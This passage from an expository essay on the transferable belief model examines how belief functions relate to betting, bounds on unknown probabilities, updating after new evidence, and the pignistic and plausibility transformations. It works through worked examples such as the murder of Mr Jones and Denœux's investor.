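B-consistency is a strong requirement. Kerkvliet and Meester give an example with four possible outcomes in which an agent's prices violate it. The agent values each bet at its average payout over outcomes 1 and 2 or over all four, whichever is lower. It pays 0.5 each for contracts on {2, 3} and {2, 4}, a total of 1, but only 0.75 in total for contracts on {2, 3, 4} and {2}, which guarantee at least as much. A cautious person who couldn't decide between two probability distributions would offer these prices, and nobody could inflict a sure loss on them. Kerkvliet and Meester acknowledge that any requirement beyond avoiding sure losses is open to debate, and theirs excludes much the same people as Smets's axioms do.

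Kerkvliet and Meester's result doesn't cover all of Smets's model. It assumes that no mass falls on the empty set, and it doesn't use the rules for combining evidence. It also doesn't settle how to update beliefs, and they expect the right method to depend on the situation. But it does show that someone can define belief by betting and still defend belief functions.

It also suggests that Smets conceded too much. He held that an agent who decides without a probability function can be shown to be irrational, but agents with separate buying and selling prices never accept bets that together guarantee a loss. They do bet differently from Smets's agents, even when the masses are the same. For a bet that pays 10 if Tom is guilty, 4 if Phil is and nothing if Ann is, Kerkvliet and Meester's agent would pay at most 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the agent values each mass at the worst payout in its set.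 Smets's detective would pay up to 6.3.

The power-plant guard could also follow this cautious method. Leaving the plant running could cost 100, and with no evidence about the circuits, the guard has to value that choice at its worst case, whether or not D3 carries a small danger. The guard would therefore shut the plant down in both versions of the story. The guard would also pay 99 to prevent a fault that there is no reason to expect.

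## Is a degree of belief in the model a bound on an unknown probability?

Many writers read bel(A) and pl(A) as the lowest and highest values that an unknown probability of A could take. On this reading, the detective's probability for "a man did it" lies between 0.7 and 1. An agent who will buy a contract for 0.7 but won't sell it for less than 1 does seem to have a probability in mind without knowing exactly what it is. Smets dates this reading to the early 1980s and blames it for serious errors in the literature.

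### The set of compatible probabilities

The mathematics makes the reading tempting. Call a probability P compatible with a belief function if, for every set A,

$$bel(A) \leq P(A) \leq pl(A).$$

Dividing each mass among the members of its set, in any proportions, gives a compatible probability. After the neighbour's testimony, for example, the detective could give all of the 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} to Phil and all of the 0.3 on Ω to Ann. The probability of A is lowest when every mass whose set has a member outside A is assigned there. Only the masses whose sets lie entirely inside A then remain in A, and their total is bel(A). Putting as much mass as possible in A gives its highest probability, pl(A). Every normalised belief function is therefore the lower limit of a set of probabilities.

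Without normalisation, no probability is compatible with a belief function that puts mass on the empty set. If the detective leaves 0.42 on the empty set after hearing both witnesses, the plausibility of the whole frame is 0.58. Every probability gives the whole frame 1, which exceeds this upper bound, so none is compatible.

Some sets of probabilities also have lower limits that aren't belief functions. The statistician Peter Walley, who represents opinion by upper and lower probabilities, mentions a simple case in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (1996): two tosses of a fair coin with an unknown correlation between them. The probability of at least one head can be as low as 1/2, if the tosses always match, and the probability of two heads can be as low as 0, if they always differ. But a belief function that gave 1/2 to heads on each toss and 0 to two heads would have to give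 "at least one head" 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1. Someone who only wants to bound an unknown probability therefore has no reason to insist on belief functions.

Smets's own objection is that there may be no probability to bound. No lottery chose the killer, and Smets denies that the detective must have a hidden precise opinion. The bounding approach starts with a probability and treats bel as a lower bound on it, given what the agent knows. Smets starts with bel, and the set of probabilities is a by-product, made up of those the agent could bet with under different betting frames. He holds that anyone who claims a probability exists is already claiming to have information.

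Sometimes a real chance exists and the agent knows it only in part, as when an urn holds 100 balls and between 30 and 40 of them are black. Smets treats such cases in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (1994). He points out that the belief, unlike the chance, would not exist without the agent, so the two differ in meaning even when the numbers are equal. With two possible outcomes, he derives a belief equal to the lowest possible chance.

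With three outcomes, the belief in an outcome can differ from its chance even when that chance is known. Suppose outcome A has a chance of 0.5, and the other 0.5 belongs either entirely to B or entirely to C. Smets's method gives A a belief of only 1/3. He answers that the belief is 0.5 on a frame containing only A and not-A. This answer is awkward because he also requires equivalent claims to receive equal belief whatever the frame. Still, the example shows that he was far from treating bel as a bound.

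### The murder of Mr Jones

So far, both sides can use the same numbers for the detective and disagree only about what the numbers mean. Once someone learns new information, the numbers differ too. Smets and Kennes designed a case to show this in their 1994 paper, reprinted in Yager and Liu's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007).

A crime boss decides that one of three people in the waiting room, Peter, Paul and Mary, will kill Mr Jones. The boss throws a die. If the number is even, Mary will do it, and if it is odd, Peter or Paul will. A judge knows all this, but doesn't know how the die fell or how the boss would have chosen between the men. The judge then learns that if the boss had not picked Peter, Peter would have gone to the police station to get a perfect alibi. Peter did go there, so he isn't the killer.

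In the transferable belief model, the die gives m({Mary}) = 0.5 and m({Peter, Paul}) = 0.5. Peter's alibi rules him out, so the mass on {Peter, Paul} moves to {Paul}. The judge now has a degree of belief of 0.5 in Paul's guilt and the same in Mary's.

A Bayesian judge also needs a probability for Paul alone before the alibi. Call it x. Conditioning on Peter's innocence gives

$$P(\text{Paul} \mid \text{not Peter}) = \frac{x}{x + 0.5}.$$

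The die determines only that Peter and Paul have a combined probability of 0.5. If the judge splits this evenly, x is 0.25 and the answer is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Someone who refuses to choose a value can apply the formula to every x from 0 to 0.5. The answer then ranges from 0, if the boss would always have picked Peter (x = 0), to 1/2, if the boss would always have picked Paul (x = 0.5).

| | Paul before the alibi | Paul after | Mary before | Mary after |
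|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the transferable belief model | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability with an even split | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| All compatible probabilities | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 |

The alibi moves the judge's belief in Paul's guilt from the bottom of the range of compatible probabilities to the top. The probability of his guilt is now below 1/2 under every compatible probability except the one on which the boss was certain to choose Paul over Peter. So once an agent has updated both bel and the probabilities initially compatible with it, bel is not always a lower bound on those probabilities.

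### What the judge learns from the alibi

In Smets and Kennes's example, Peter is certain to have an alibi if the boss didn't choose him, so "Peter has an alibi" is equivalent to "Peter is not the killer". For a Bayesian, this makes the alibi evidence about the die. Peter was bound to have an alibi if the die chose a woman, but if it chose a man, he would have one only if the boss picked Paul. The alibi therefore raises the probability that Mary is the killer, unless the judge was already certain that the boss would pick Paul if the die chose a man.

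A Bayesian would reach 1/2 under a different procedure. Suppose the police had promised to clear one innocent man, tossing a coin if both were innocent, and they cleared Peter. If the 0.5 probability that the killer is a man is split evenly between Peter and Paul, the probability that Paul is guilty, which forces the police to clear Peter, is 0.25. The probability that Mary is guilty and the coin picks Peter is also 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Paul and Mary are equally likely. The police were going to clear one of the men anyway, so clearing Peter doesn't change the probability that the killer is a man. In the original story, Peter might have had no alibi, and the judge would then have known that he was guilty.

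Smets and Kennes know that a Bayesian can match their answer in the original story only by assuming that the boss would always have picked Paul. They say this assumption fits a Peter who "was not and could not have been the killer", whereas the evidence is that he wasn't but could have been. They deny that their model contains the assumption, since it never assigns a probability to the boss's choice between the men. They think the dispute is ultimately about whether the fact that Peter might have been the killer is relevant to a bet on the killer's sex, as Bayesians believe and they do not.

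They also retell the story with a pack of 52 cards, in which a red card means Mary and a black card means a man. They reject the claim that somewhere between 0 and 26 cards would have made Paul the killer, because no card has Paul's name on it. If some black cards named Paul and the others named Peter, in an unknown proportion, it would be appropriate to condition every compatible probability, but they regard that as a different problem.

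They concede that the even split is the most natural assumption for a Bayesian. The judge ought to reach the same odds on the killer's sex if Paul had the alibi instead of Peter, and this holds only if x = 0.25. The transferable belief model also gives the same odds in both cases, because the 0.5 moves to whichever man remains. But the judge's belief in "a man" will then be 1/2 if Peter has an alibi and 1 if he doesn't, so the judge can foresee that news about Peter will never lower it. Critics base a sure-loss argument on this. I think the Bayesian has the better argument in this story, since the alibi is evidence for Mary even if the judge has no idea how the boss chooses between men.

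Smets's case for ignoring that effect depends on treating two kinds of information alike. In the example of the broken circuit, the degree of belief is 0.3 that it came from factory A and 0.7 that it came from factory B. The sensor shows that this one circuit isn't pink. Smets compares this with learning a fact about a whole class, that none of the B circuits in the equipment was pink.

After learning the fact about the class, everyone should keep 0.3 for factory A. Anyone who had divided the 0.7 between white and pink wrongly assumed that there were pink circuits, and has to start again from the beliefs held before that division. After the sensor reading, the Bayesian raises the figure for A, but Smets still keeps it at 0.3. He argues that the beliefs concern only the broken circuit, and that for this circuit "made by B" now means "white" in both cases.

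In the murder example, the fact about a class would be that the boss never uses Peter for killings, and everyone would then give Paul 1/2. The alibi is a fact about one case, and the model treats it the same way. Smets is right that the two kinds of fact are similar, since both rule out the same answers. But they differ in what else might have happened, since a pink circuit could have failed the sensor's test and Peter could have lacked an alibi. Someone who thinks these possibilities affect the strength of evidence will not accept that the two kinds of fact are equivalent.

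The model does distinguish the two kinds of news when they rule out different things. In another example from Smets and Kennes, an officer throws a die to choose one of three soldiers, each with probability 1/3, to guard one of three posts:

| Soldier | Posts the soldier might choose |
|---|---|
| S1 | 1 or 2 |
| S2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| S3 | always 2 |

If an attacker learns that soldiers avoid post 2 when they can because it is unpleasant, then S1 goes to post 1, S2 to post 1 or 3, and S3 still to post 2, so the masses are 1/3 on each of {1}, {1, 3} and {2}. If the attacker instead sees that post 2 is empty, that rules out S3, and after normalisation the masses are 1/2 on each of {1} and {1, 3}.

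The same disagreement arises in the second case. If all of each soldier's options are equally likely, S2 had a 2/3 chance of avoiding post 2 and S1 only 1/2. Given that the post is empty, S2 is therefore more likely than S1 to be the guard, by 4/7 to 3/7. In the model the two soldiers stay equal, because its only probabilities are those of the officer's die.

### Other readings of belief functions

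Smets's answer to the murder case depends on having no probabilities for the individual men, which Dempster wouldn't accept. Dempster would start with the die, giving each result probability 1/2, and map "even" to {Mary} and "odd" to {Peter, Paul}. He assumes that each suspect has a probability, though its value is unknown, so the statement "Paul's probability is between 0 and 1/2" is meaningful. After the alibi, he maps "odd" to {Paul} and leaves the die's probabilities unchanged. This gives Smets's 1/2, but Dempster then has to answer Levi's question of why the alibi shouldn't affect the probability that the die came up odd. Dempster and Shafer continued to disagree with Smets on the wider issue, writing in their foreword to Yager and Liu's collection that the theory "is best regarded as a way of using probability".

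Shafer explained belief functions in the 1980s through stories about coded messages. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Kathryn Laskey, 1987) gives a version in which a spy reports on whether the enemy will attack at dawn, using a code picked by chance. The message is BANANA. Under one code, which has probability 2/3, this means there will be no attack. Under the other, which has probability 1/3, it means the spy couldn't find out. The degree of belief in "no attack" is therefore 2/3.

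Laskey shows that a Bayesian's answer also depends on what the spy was likely to discover. Suppose the Bayesian thought beforehand that the spy was ten times as likely to fail as to establish that there would be no attack. After the message, the odds that the spy established there would be no attack are 2 to 10, and the probability of no attack could be as low as 1/6. So a belief of 2/3 isn't a lower bound on the Bayesian's probability even before any further news.

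Laskey then alters the less likely code so that BANANA can mean either "no attack" or "couldn't find out". The masses don't change, because that code still leaves the question open, but the Bayesian's odds rise to 3 to 10. Anyone who thinks "no attack" has become more credible has a reason to reject the way Shafer derives beliefs from codes.

Jürg Kohlas and Paul-André Monney keep Dempster's structure in their theory of hints, but describe it without reference to an agent's opinions. A hint is a piece of information with several possible interpretations, exactly one of which is correct, and each interpretation has a probability. An interpretation supports a claim if the claim must be true whenever that interpretation is correct. The degree of support for the claim is the total probability of the interpretations that support it. Denœux, in *Theory of belief functions*, similarly reads m(A)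 as the probability of knowing only that the answer is in A, which is different from a bound on the probability that A is true. Smets considers hints conceptually very close to his model, but he takes belief as basic and doesn't need a probability over interpretations.

Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin, in "Two views of belief" (1992), argued that people use belief functions for two purposes and often confuse them. One use is as a generalised probability, when an agent knows the probabilities of only some events. The judge knows the probability of "a man" but not that of "Paul". The largest event inside {Paul} with a known probability is the empty set, so Paul's lower value is 0. The smallest event containing {Paul} with a known probability is "a man", so his upper value is 0.5. These values are bel and pl, and here they do bound an unknown probability. An agent with a generalised probability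 should update it by conditioning every compatible probability, which gives Paul a range of 0 to 1/2 after the alibi.

A belief function can also represent evidence, which Halpern and Fagin define as something that changes a prior probability into a new one. Dempster's rule is suitable for combining belief functions of this kind. Smets agrees that one shouldn't apply the rule to bounds on a probability, but he disagrees that a belief function must represent either bounds or evidence in this sense, since the degrees of belief in his model neither bound a probability nor change a prior.

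The computer scientist Judea Pearl interpreted bel(A) as the probability that A is provable, and Enrique Ruspini gave a similar account in terms of knowledge. Sometimes the evidence proves neither a claim nor its denial, which explains why the two beliefs can add up to less than one. This fits Smets's static picture, but conditioning raises a difficulty. If the judge conditions on "it is provable that Peter is innocent", the formula is

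$$\frac{bel(\{\text{Mary}\})}{bel(\{\text{Mary}, \text{Paul}\})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 1,$$

and Mary is certainly guilty. The reason is that, before the alibi, only an even number on the die would have proved Peter innocent, so the judge has in effect learned that the number was even. Smets notes that one can recover his own rule by letting the news change what is provable, instead of using it to select among the cases where something was already provable. The alibi is news of that kind, so on this understanding Pearl's reading and the transferable belief model agree on 1/2.

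Walley rejects the bounding reading as firmly as Smets does, but for a different reason. He interprets a lower probability as a buying price, as Kerkvliet and Meester later did, and does not assume that a precise probability lies above it. Every normalised belief function can serve as a set of such prices. Smets could accept this as a description of cautious betting, but not as the meaning of belief. Walley also updates differently from Smets. After the alibi, his judge would bet at the rates given by the compatible probabilities, and so would pay nothing for a contract on Paul and sell one for 1/2.

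Walley's theory also requires fewer exact numbers. Dempster's mapping needs an exact reliability for the neighbour, but under Walley's theory the detective need only judge that the reliability is at least 0.7 to derive a lower probability of 0.7 for "a man".

His main criticism is of Dempster's rule. Its defenders usually justify multiplying the masses by saying that the witnesses are independent. Suppose the neighbour and the taxi driver have never met, so that learning whether the neighbour was right, without learning what the neighbour said, would not change the detective's trust in the driver. Walley argues that this isn't enough, because the figures of 0.7 and 0.6 must express the detective's trust in each witness after hearing the actual testimony, and the witnesses must be independent at that point.

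Whether one witness is right often isn't independent of whether the other is. If their testimonies agree in many details, learning that one is right should increase the detective's trust in the other. If one witness reports a man and the other a woman, learning that one is right shows that the other is wrong. The combination rule multiplies the same numbers in either case.

Smets can resist part of Walley's criticism as he resisted Levi, by refusing to assign the joint probabilities it requires. But he still needs the two bodies of evidence to be distinct, and Walley's cases show that the detective can't establish this just by checking that the witnesses never spoke to each other.

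## How does a belief become a probability when a bet is due?

A detective who follows Smets's model can run most of an inquiry without a probability, but not the decision whether to arrest Tom tonight. After the neighbour's testimony, the detective's belief in Tom's guilt is 0 and its plausibility is 1, and neither number will do for calculating an expected utility. Smets's solution is to divide each mass equally among the members of its set and add up what each suspect receives. The total is the suspect's pignistic probability:

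$$BetP(\omega) = \sum_{A \,:\, \omega \in A} \frac{m(A)}{|A|\,(1 - m(\emptyset))}$$

Here |A| is the number of answers in A, and the factor 1 − m(∅) makes the probabilities add up to one when some mass lies on the empty set.

Phil's probability is half of the 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} plus a third of the 0.3 on Ω, or 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45. Tom's is the same, and Ann's is 0.10. Once the camera evidence rules out Phil, Tom's probability is all of the 0.7 plus half of the 0.3, or 0.85, and Ann's is the remaining 0.15.

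| Evidence | Phil | Tom | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Neighbour, then the camera clears Phil | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Neighbour and taxi driver, no camera | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

With both witnesses and no camera, the detective still believes "a man" more than "a woman", but Ann is the most likely single suspect because the men's mass is divided among them and hers is not.

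Each suspect receives all the mass on that suspect alone and part of the mass on each larger set that includes the suspect. If the empty set has no mass, BetP therefore lies between bel and pl. Many other ways of dividing the masses also give probabilities between bel and pl, and the Dutch book argument doesn't determine which to use. Denœux (2019) points out in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* that the argument supports basing forced bets on a probability, however it is constructed.

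### A drink for an unknown visitor

Smets defends equal sharing with an example. One of two friends, G and J, will visit you this evening, and a fair coin toss will decide which. You can buy only one drink (coke, wine or beer), and you want it to be the one your guest will ask for.

To put numbers on the story, suppose you know only that G won't want coke, so all your mass for G is on {wine, beer}. A fairly reliable source says that J will want coke, so for J you have 0.6 on {coke} and 0.4 on all three drinks. You could work out a betting probability for each friend and average the two, because each friend has an even chance of coming:

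| | Coke | Wine | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| If G comes | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| If J comes | 0.733 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.317 | 0.317 |

You could also average your beliefs first. That gives masses of 0.5 on {wine, beer}, 0.3 on {coke} and 0.2 on all three drinks. Dividing each mass equally among its drinks gives coke 0.3 + 0.2/3 = 0.367, and wine and beer 0.317 each. The result is the same if you divide first and then average.

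Smets requires this agreement of any method for turning beliefs into probabilities. If Γ stands for the method, the requirement, called linearity, is that for every α between 0 and 1

$$\Gamma(\alpha\, bel_1 + (1-\alpha)\, bel_2) = \alpha\, \Gamma(bel_1) + (1-\alpha)\, \Gamma(bel_2).$$

He adds two requirements that he regards as hardly open to argument. The first, anonymity, is that swapping the names of the options swaps their probabilities and changes nothing else. The second is that an impossible event has a probability of zero.

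Only equal sharing meets all three requirements, and the proof is short for belief functions. Every mass function is a mixture of simpler ones that each put all the mass on a single set. Your opinion about J, for example, is 0.6 of "certainly coke" and 0.4 of "no idea". By linearity, your probabilities for J must mix the probabilities you would use in those two states, with the same weights. So we only need to decide which probabilities to use when you know only that the answer is in some set A.

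In that state, the options outside A are impossible and get zero, so the members of A share a probability of one. If you exchange the names of two members, your mass function stays the same because it assigns mass only to A as a whole. Anonymity therefore requires the two members to have the same probability, so each member gets 1/|A|. Weighting these shares by m(A) and adding them up gives the pignistic formula.

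As Denœux mentions, these numbers are known as the Shapley value in cooperative game theory. Suppose the suspects enter a room one at a time in random order, and you credit each with the increase in bel when they arrive. There are six possible orders. Phil's credit is 0.7 if he comes second, after Tom, 1 if he comes last (in two orders), and 0 otherwise, so his average credit is 2.7/6 = 0.45.

### What linearity rests on

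In the story, averaging the probabilities follows from the law of total probability, because the coin is fair and the probabilities for each friend are the ones you would use if that friend came. Averaging the beliefs needs more justification.

Smets supplied one in 1990 for any graded measure of belief, not only for belief functions. He assumed that your belief about the visitor's drink depends only on your corresponding beliefs about the two friends. It should vary continuously with those beliefs, increase when either increases, and equal their shared value when they are the same. He then considered four cases, which we can picture as four friends split into two pairs. One toss decides which pair is in play, and a second decides who comes from that pair. If you exchange one member of each pair, everyone keeps the same chance of coming, so your beliefs must stay the same. By a known theorem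 on functional equations, the only rules that satisfy these conditions are weighted averages, possibly on a rescaled measure of belief. The rescaling drops out because beliefs that are already probabilities have to average in the usual way.

Smets relies on the law of total probability for the coin, but he refuses to revise betting probabilities by conditioning when Peter produces an alibi in the murder of Mr Jones. A difference between the two cases explains this apparent inconsistency. Each mass in the drinks story concerns one friend, so the toss keeps some masses whole and removes others. The alibi divides the mass on {Peter, Paul}, because it rules out one member and leaves the other. Linearity requires agreement only about events of known chance that never divide a mass, and Smets and the Bayesian already agree on those.

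Linearity was at first just an axiom, and according to Denœux people did not generally find it compelling. In a 2005 paper, Smets argued that the requirement is "not ad hoc but unavoidable" for anyone who accepts expected utility theory. In the drinks story, that theory implies that the value of buying wine before the toss is the average of its value if G comes and its value if J comes. For this to hold for every drink and any utilities you attach to the outcomes, the probabilities must average in the same way. Denœux finds Smets's full argument complex and thinks it needs critical re-examination.

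Even if the argument is sound, linearity doesn't produce the equal shares. A rule that always gave all of a mass to the alphabetically first member of its set would also be linear. Anonymity excludes that rule by treating ignorance about which member of A is the answer as a reason to give the members equal probabilities. Smets acknowledges this by calling his result a generalised principle of insufficient reason. Under the original principle, associated with Laplace, someone with no reason to favour any option should treat them all as equally probable. Belief functions were supposed to make that principle unnecessary, but Smets, who avoids it when representing beliefs, still needs it for bets.

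### Splitting an option

A familiar weakness of the principle is that the equal shares depend on how one counts the possibilities. Suppose the detective divides Tom into "Tom with a key" and "Tom without a key". The 0.7 is now split among three members and the 0.3 among four, so Tom's two versions together get 0.617, Phil gets 0.308, and Ann gets 0.075. A detective who would have refused to pay 0.55 for a contract on Tom should now accept, despite having learned nothing about the murder.

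Smets replies that the detective has to fix the betting frame before calculating, and that the available bets determine that frame. Two possibilities count as separate options only if a stake on one can differ from the stake on the other. If every available bet pays the same whether or not Tom has a key, then Tom is a single option and his probability is 0.45.

An example from Denœux shows what this reply achieves. An investor is choosing among four shares whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. The investor assigns masses of 0.4 to {scenario 1}, 0.2 to {scenario 1, scenario 2}, 0.1 to {scenario 3} and 0.3 to the set of all three.

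| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Pignistic utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 31.8 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| Share 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 43.8 | 30.2 | 54.8 |
| Share 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 21.8 | 2.8 | 49.7 |
| Share 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 33.4 | 22.3 | 49.3 |

The pignistic probabilities of the scenarios are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the pignistic utility of a share is its expected payoff under these probabilities. The lower expectation instead multiplies each mass by the worst payoff in its set and sums the products, while the upper expectation uses the best payoff. For share 1, the lower expectation is 0.4 × 37 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.1 × 23 + 0.3 × 23 = 29.0.

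To illustrate the trouble with equal sharing, Denœux divides scenario 1 according to whether there is life on Mars. The payoffs don't change, but with the masses above, the pignistic utility of share 4 falls from 33.4 to 30.2 and that of share 1 rises from 31.8 to 32.9. An investor who couldn't get share 2 would now buy share 1 instead of share 4. Smets's reply fully resolves this case, because each share pays the same with or without life on Mars, so the two versions of scenario 1 should be treated as one.

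The reply works less well if the investor can also buy shares in a space company. Suppose these pay 97 in scenario 2 and nothing in scenario 3, and in scenario 1 pay 1 if there is life on Mars and nothing if there isn't. Their pignistic utility is only about 14, so the investor won't buy them. But stakes on the two versions of scenario 1 can now differ, so the betting frame has to include both, and this moves share 1 ahead of share 4. In the same way, a trivial danger in one state changed the power-plant guard's decision about shutting down. Denœux thinks such reversals count against minimax regret, a rule that picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, and the same criticism applies to the pignistic rule. He adds that it isn't always clear how to choose a betting frame, and that people who apply the rule often overlook the choice.

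By Wilson's theorem of 1993, the pignistic expected utility of an option ranges between its lower and upper expectations, depending on how the answers are divided more finely. The investor could bring share 1 close to its minimum by dividing scenario 2 into 100 versions and scenario 3 into 10,000. Nearly all of the 0.2 on {scenario 1, scenario 2} then goes to scenario 2, where share 1 pays 25, and nearly all of the 0.3 goes to scenario 3, where it pays 23. The pignistic expected utility of share 1 is then 29.03, and its lower expectation is 29.

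Smets concluded from Wilson's work that the betting probabilities obtained in this way are all the probabilities compatible with bel, whereas Denœux calls them a strict subset. At least part of the difference comes from the extreme probabilities, which are compatible with bel but can't be obtained in this way. However finely one divides Tom, Phil keeps some share of the 0.7, so Tom's probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it.

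The theorem also means that the masses alone narrow the value of share 1 only to the interval from 29.0 to 35.6. The single figure of 31.8 also depends on the decision to count three scenarios.

### Sharing by plausibility

The best-known alternative method of producing a probability uses only the plausibilities of the single answers, rescaled to add up to one:

$$PlP(\omega) = \frac{pl(\{\omega\})}{\sum_{\omega'} pl(\{\omega'\})}$$

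After the neighbour's testimony the plausibilities are 1 for Phil, 1 for Tom and 0.3 for Ann, and dividing by their sum, 2.3, gives probabilities of 0.435, 0.435 and 0.130. Voorbraak proposed this plausibility transformation in 1989 as a computationally efficient approximation to a belief function. Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, argue that it is the correct transformation for anyone who combines evidence by Dempster's rule.

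Their main argument is Voorbraak's theorem that combining several mass functions by Dempster's rule and then transforming the result gives the same probabilities as transforming each one, multiplying the probabilities and rescaling, as in Bayes's rule. This holds because the intersection of two sets contains Tom exactly when both sets do, so the plausibility of a single answer after combination is the product of its plausibilities before, apart from rescaling. When the camera clears Phil, for example, ordinary conditioning takes Tom from 0.435 to 0.435/0.565 = 0.77. Transferring the masses first and then rescaling the plausibilities of 1 and 0.3 also gives 0.77. Pignistic probabilities don't have this property. In this example, conditioning the old ones gives Tom 0.82, while the new masses give him 0.85.

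The two methods can give different answers about who is the most likely culprit. After the neighbour and the taxi driver have both testified, the plausibility transformation gives each man a probability of 0.36 and Ann 0.27, while the pignistic transformation gives each man 0.31 and Ann 0.38.

Cobb and Shenoy also use an example with thirty sensors that report whether an aircraft is a friend or a foe. Eleven sensors are 99 per cent reliable, and ten of these indicate a friend. The other nineteen are 90 per cent reliable, and eighteen of these indicate a foe. Combining all thirty mass functions by Dempster's rule makes a friend about ten times as likely as a foe. Converting each report into a pignistic probability before multiplying makes a foe about eleven times as likely as a friend. Equal sharing turns a 99 per cent reliable report into odds of 199 to 1, instead of the 100 to 1 given by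 the plausibilities, and a 90 per cent reliable report into 19 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Each early conversion therefore roughly doubles the odds, which favours a foe because there are eight more reports of a foe than of a friend.

Smets would say that one should combine the masses first and convert only the result. The pignistic probability of a friend is then also about 0.91, so the example warns against converting too early but isn't an objection to Smets's procedure. Cobb and Shenoy find this answer unsatisfactory because decisions and inferences alternate in practice and can't be separated. But an agent can act on a probability today and still keep the masses for tomorrow's calculation. Alternation is a more serious problem for a detective who must now price a contract on Tom that is void if Phil is the killer. Today's pignistic probabilities imply a price of 0.82, although the detective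 knows that the figure will be 0.85 if the camera clears Phil.

The plausibility transformation gives up linearity and can give strange results. In the murder of Mr Jones, the boss's throw of a die gives Mary a known chance of one half. All three suspects have a plausibility of one half, so the transformation gives Mary a probability of 1/3. Cobb and Shenoy concede that someone could exploit a person who kept betting on Mary at that rate. They answer that pignistic bettors are vulnerable too, since they would offer odds of 2 to 1 on Mary against Peter and would lose if the boss always preferred Peter to Paul. But the plausibility bettor's mistake is worse, because a bettor knows the chances of the die and cannot know the boss's preference.

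They draw another argument from the same story. Combining two independent but identical pieces of this evidence by Dempster's rule leaves the masses unchanged, and the plausibility probabilities stay at 1/3 each. But multiplying the pignistic probabilities by themselves and renormalizing raises Mary's probability from 1/2 to 2/3. This is another argument against using pignistic probabilities to store evidence, a use that Smets also rejects.

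Smets offered his own counterexample, with seventy hypotheses. It assigns a mass of 0.30 to {h1}, 0.01 to {h2} and 0.69 to the set of all hypotheses from h2 to h70. The pignistic probability of h1 is 0.30 and that of h2 is 0.02, but h2 has a plausibility of 0.70 and h1 only 0.30, so the plausibility transformation makes h2 more than twice as likely as h1. Cobb and Shenoy defend this result. They say that sharing the 0.69 equally treats it as if a random draw had decided among the 69 hypotheses, an assumption that is not part of a belief function. They also note that combining about 500 independent pieces of evidence with these same masses by Dempster's rule would make h2 practically certain.

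A pignistic bettor who received all 500 pieces of evidence would combine the masses and reach the same conclusion. For a bet based on just one piece, rescaling the plausibilities gives h1 a probability of only 0.006, although direct evidence supports it to degree 0.30. Cobb and Shenoy accept probabilities below bel because they reject reading bel as a bound. Smets rejected that reading too, but one can still find it strange to offer odds of more than 150 to 1 against a hypothesis one believes to degree 0.30. Denœux, writing sixteen years later, knew of no argument for using this probability to make decisions.

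The transformation does not avoid the problem of splitting either. If Tom with a key and Tom without a key each have a plausibility of 1, Tom's total probability rises from 0.435 to 0.606.

### Deciding without a single probability

Both transformations lose information, as a simple example from Cobb and Shenoy shows. Someone who knows nothing about three options has a very different mass function from someone who knows that the three are equally likely, but both transformations give each option 1/3 in either case. Many people do treat such cases differently when they bet. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg made famous. The pignistic probability of each colour is 1/3, so a pignistic bettor is indifferent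 in both comparisons. Ranking the bets by lower expectation produces the common pattern, since the lower expectation is 1/3 of the prize for red, 0 for black, 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

A compromise between lower and upper expectations goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, who proposed it for choices under complete ignorance. The agent chooses a pessimism index α between 0 and 1 and values each option at

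$$\alpha \times \text{lower expectation} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{upper expectation}.$$

Strat (1990) observes in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* that no theory can determine what to do on insufficient information without an added assumption. He interprets α as the agent's probability that whatever the evidence leaves open will turn out unfavourably.

In Denœux's example, share 2 has the highest lower and upper expectations, so it is the best choice for every value of α and under both the pignistic and plausibility transformations. The rules disagree only if share 2 is unavailable. An investor with α above about 0.67 would then buy share 1, one with α below about 0.02 would buy share 3, and anyone in between would buy share 4. Share 4 is also the best choice under the pignistic transformation, with the three scenarios as the betting frame, and under the plausibility transformation,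 which gives shares 1, 3 and 4 values of 30.6, 28.9 and 37.7.

Jaffray supplied axioms for rules of this type in *Linear utility theory for belief functions* (1989). He started from the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used to justify expected utility for known probabilities. The agent can rank all options consistently, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, and mixing two options with a third in the same proportion preserves their order. Jaffray applied the conditions to belief functions over outcomes, and they hold exactly when the value of an option is a sum over its masses,

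$$U = \sum_{A} m(A)\, U(A),$$

where U(A) is the value of knowing only that the outcome will be in A. The pignistic rule has this form, with U(A) as the average utility in A. Jaffray and Smets therefore agree on averaging over events of known chance, which is all that the drinks story requires.

They differ on a further condition, dominance. Under dominance, A is at least as good as B if A's worst outcome is at least as good as B's worst and A's best is at least as good as B's best. U(A) then depends only on the worst and best outcomes in A, which rules out equal sharing. If the degree of pessimism is constant, the result is Hurwicz's rule.

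Suppose you know only that offer A will pay 1, 2 or 101 and offer B will pay 0, 99 or 100. By dominance you should take A. Averaging the payoffs favours B, by about 66 to 35. Jaffray's reason for dominance is that one can always describe the possible states so that A pays at least as much in every one. Here, four states would do it:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
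| Offer A | 1 | 2 | 101 | 101 |
| Offer B | 0 | 0 | 99 | 100 |

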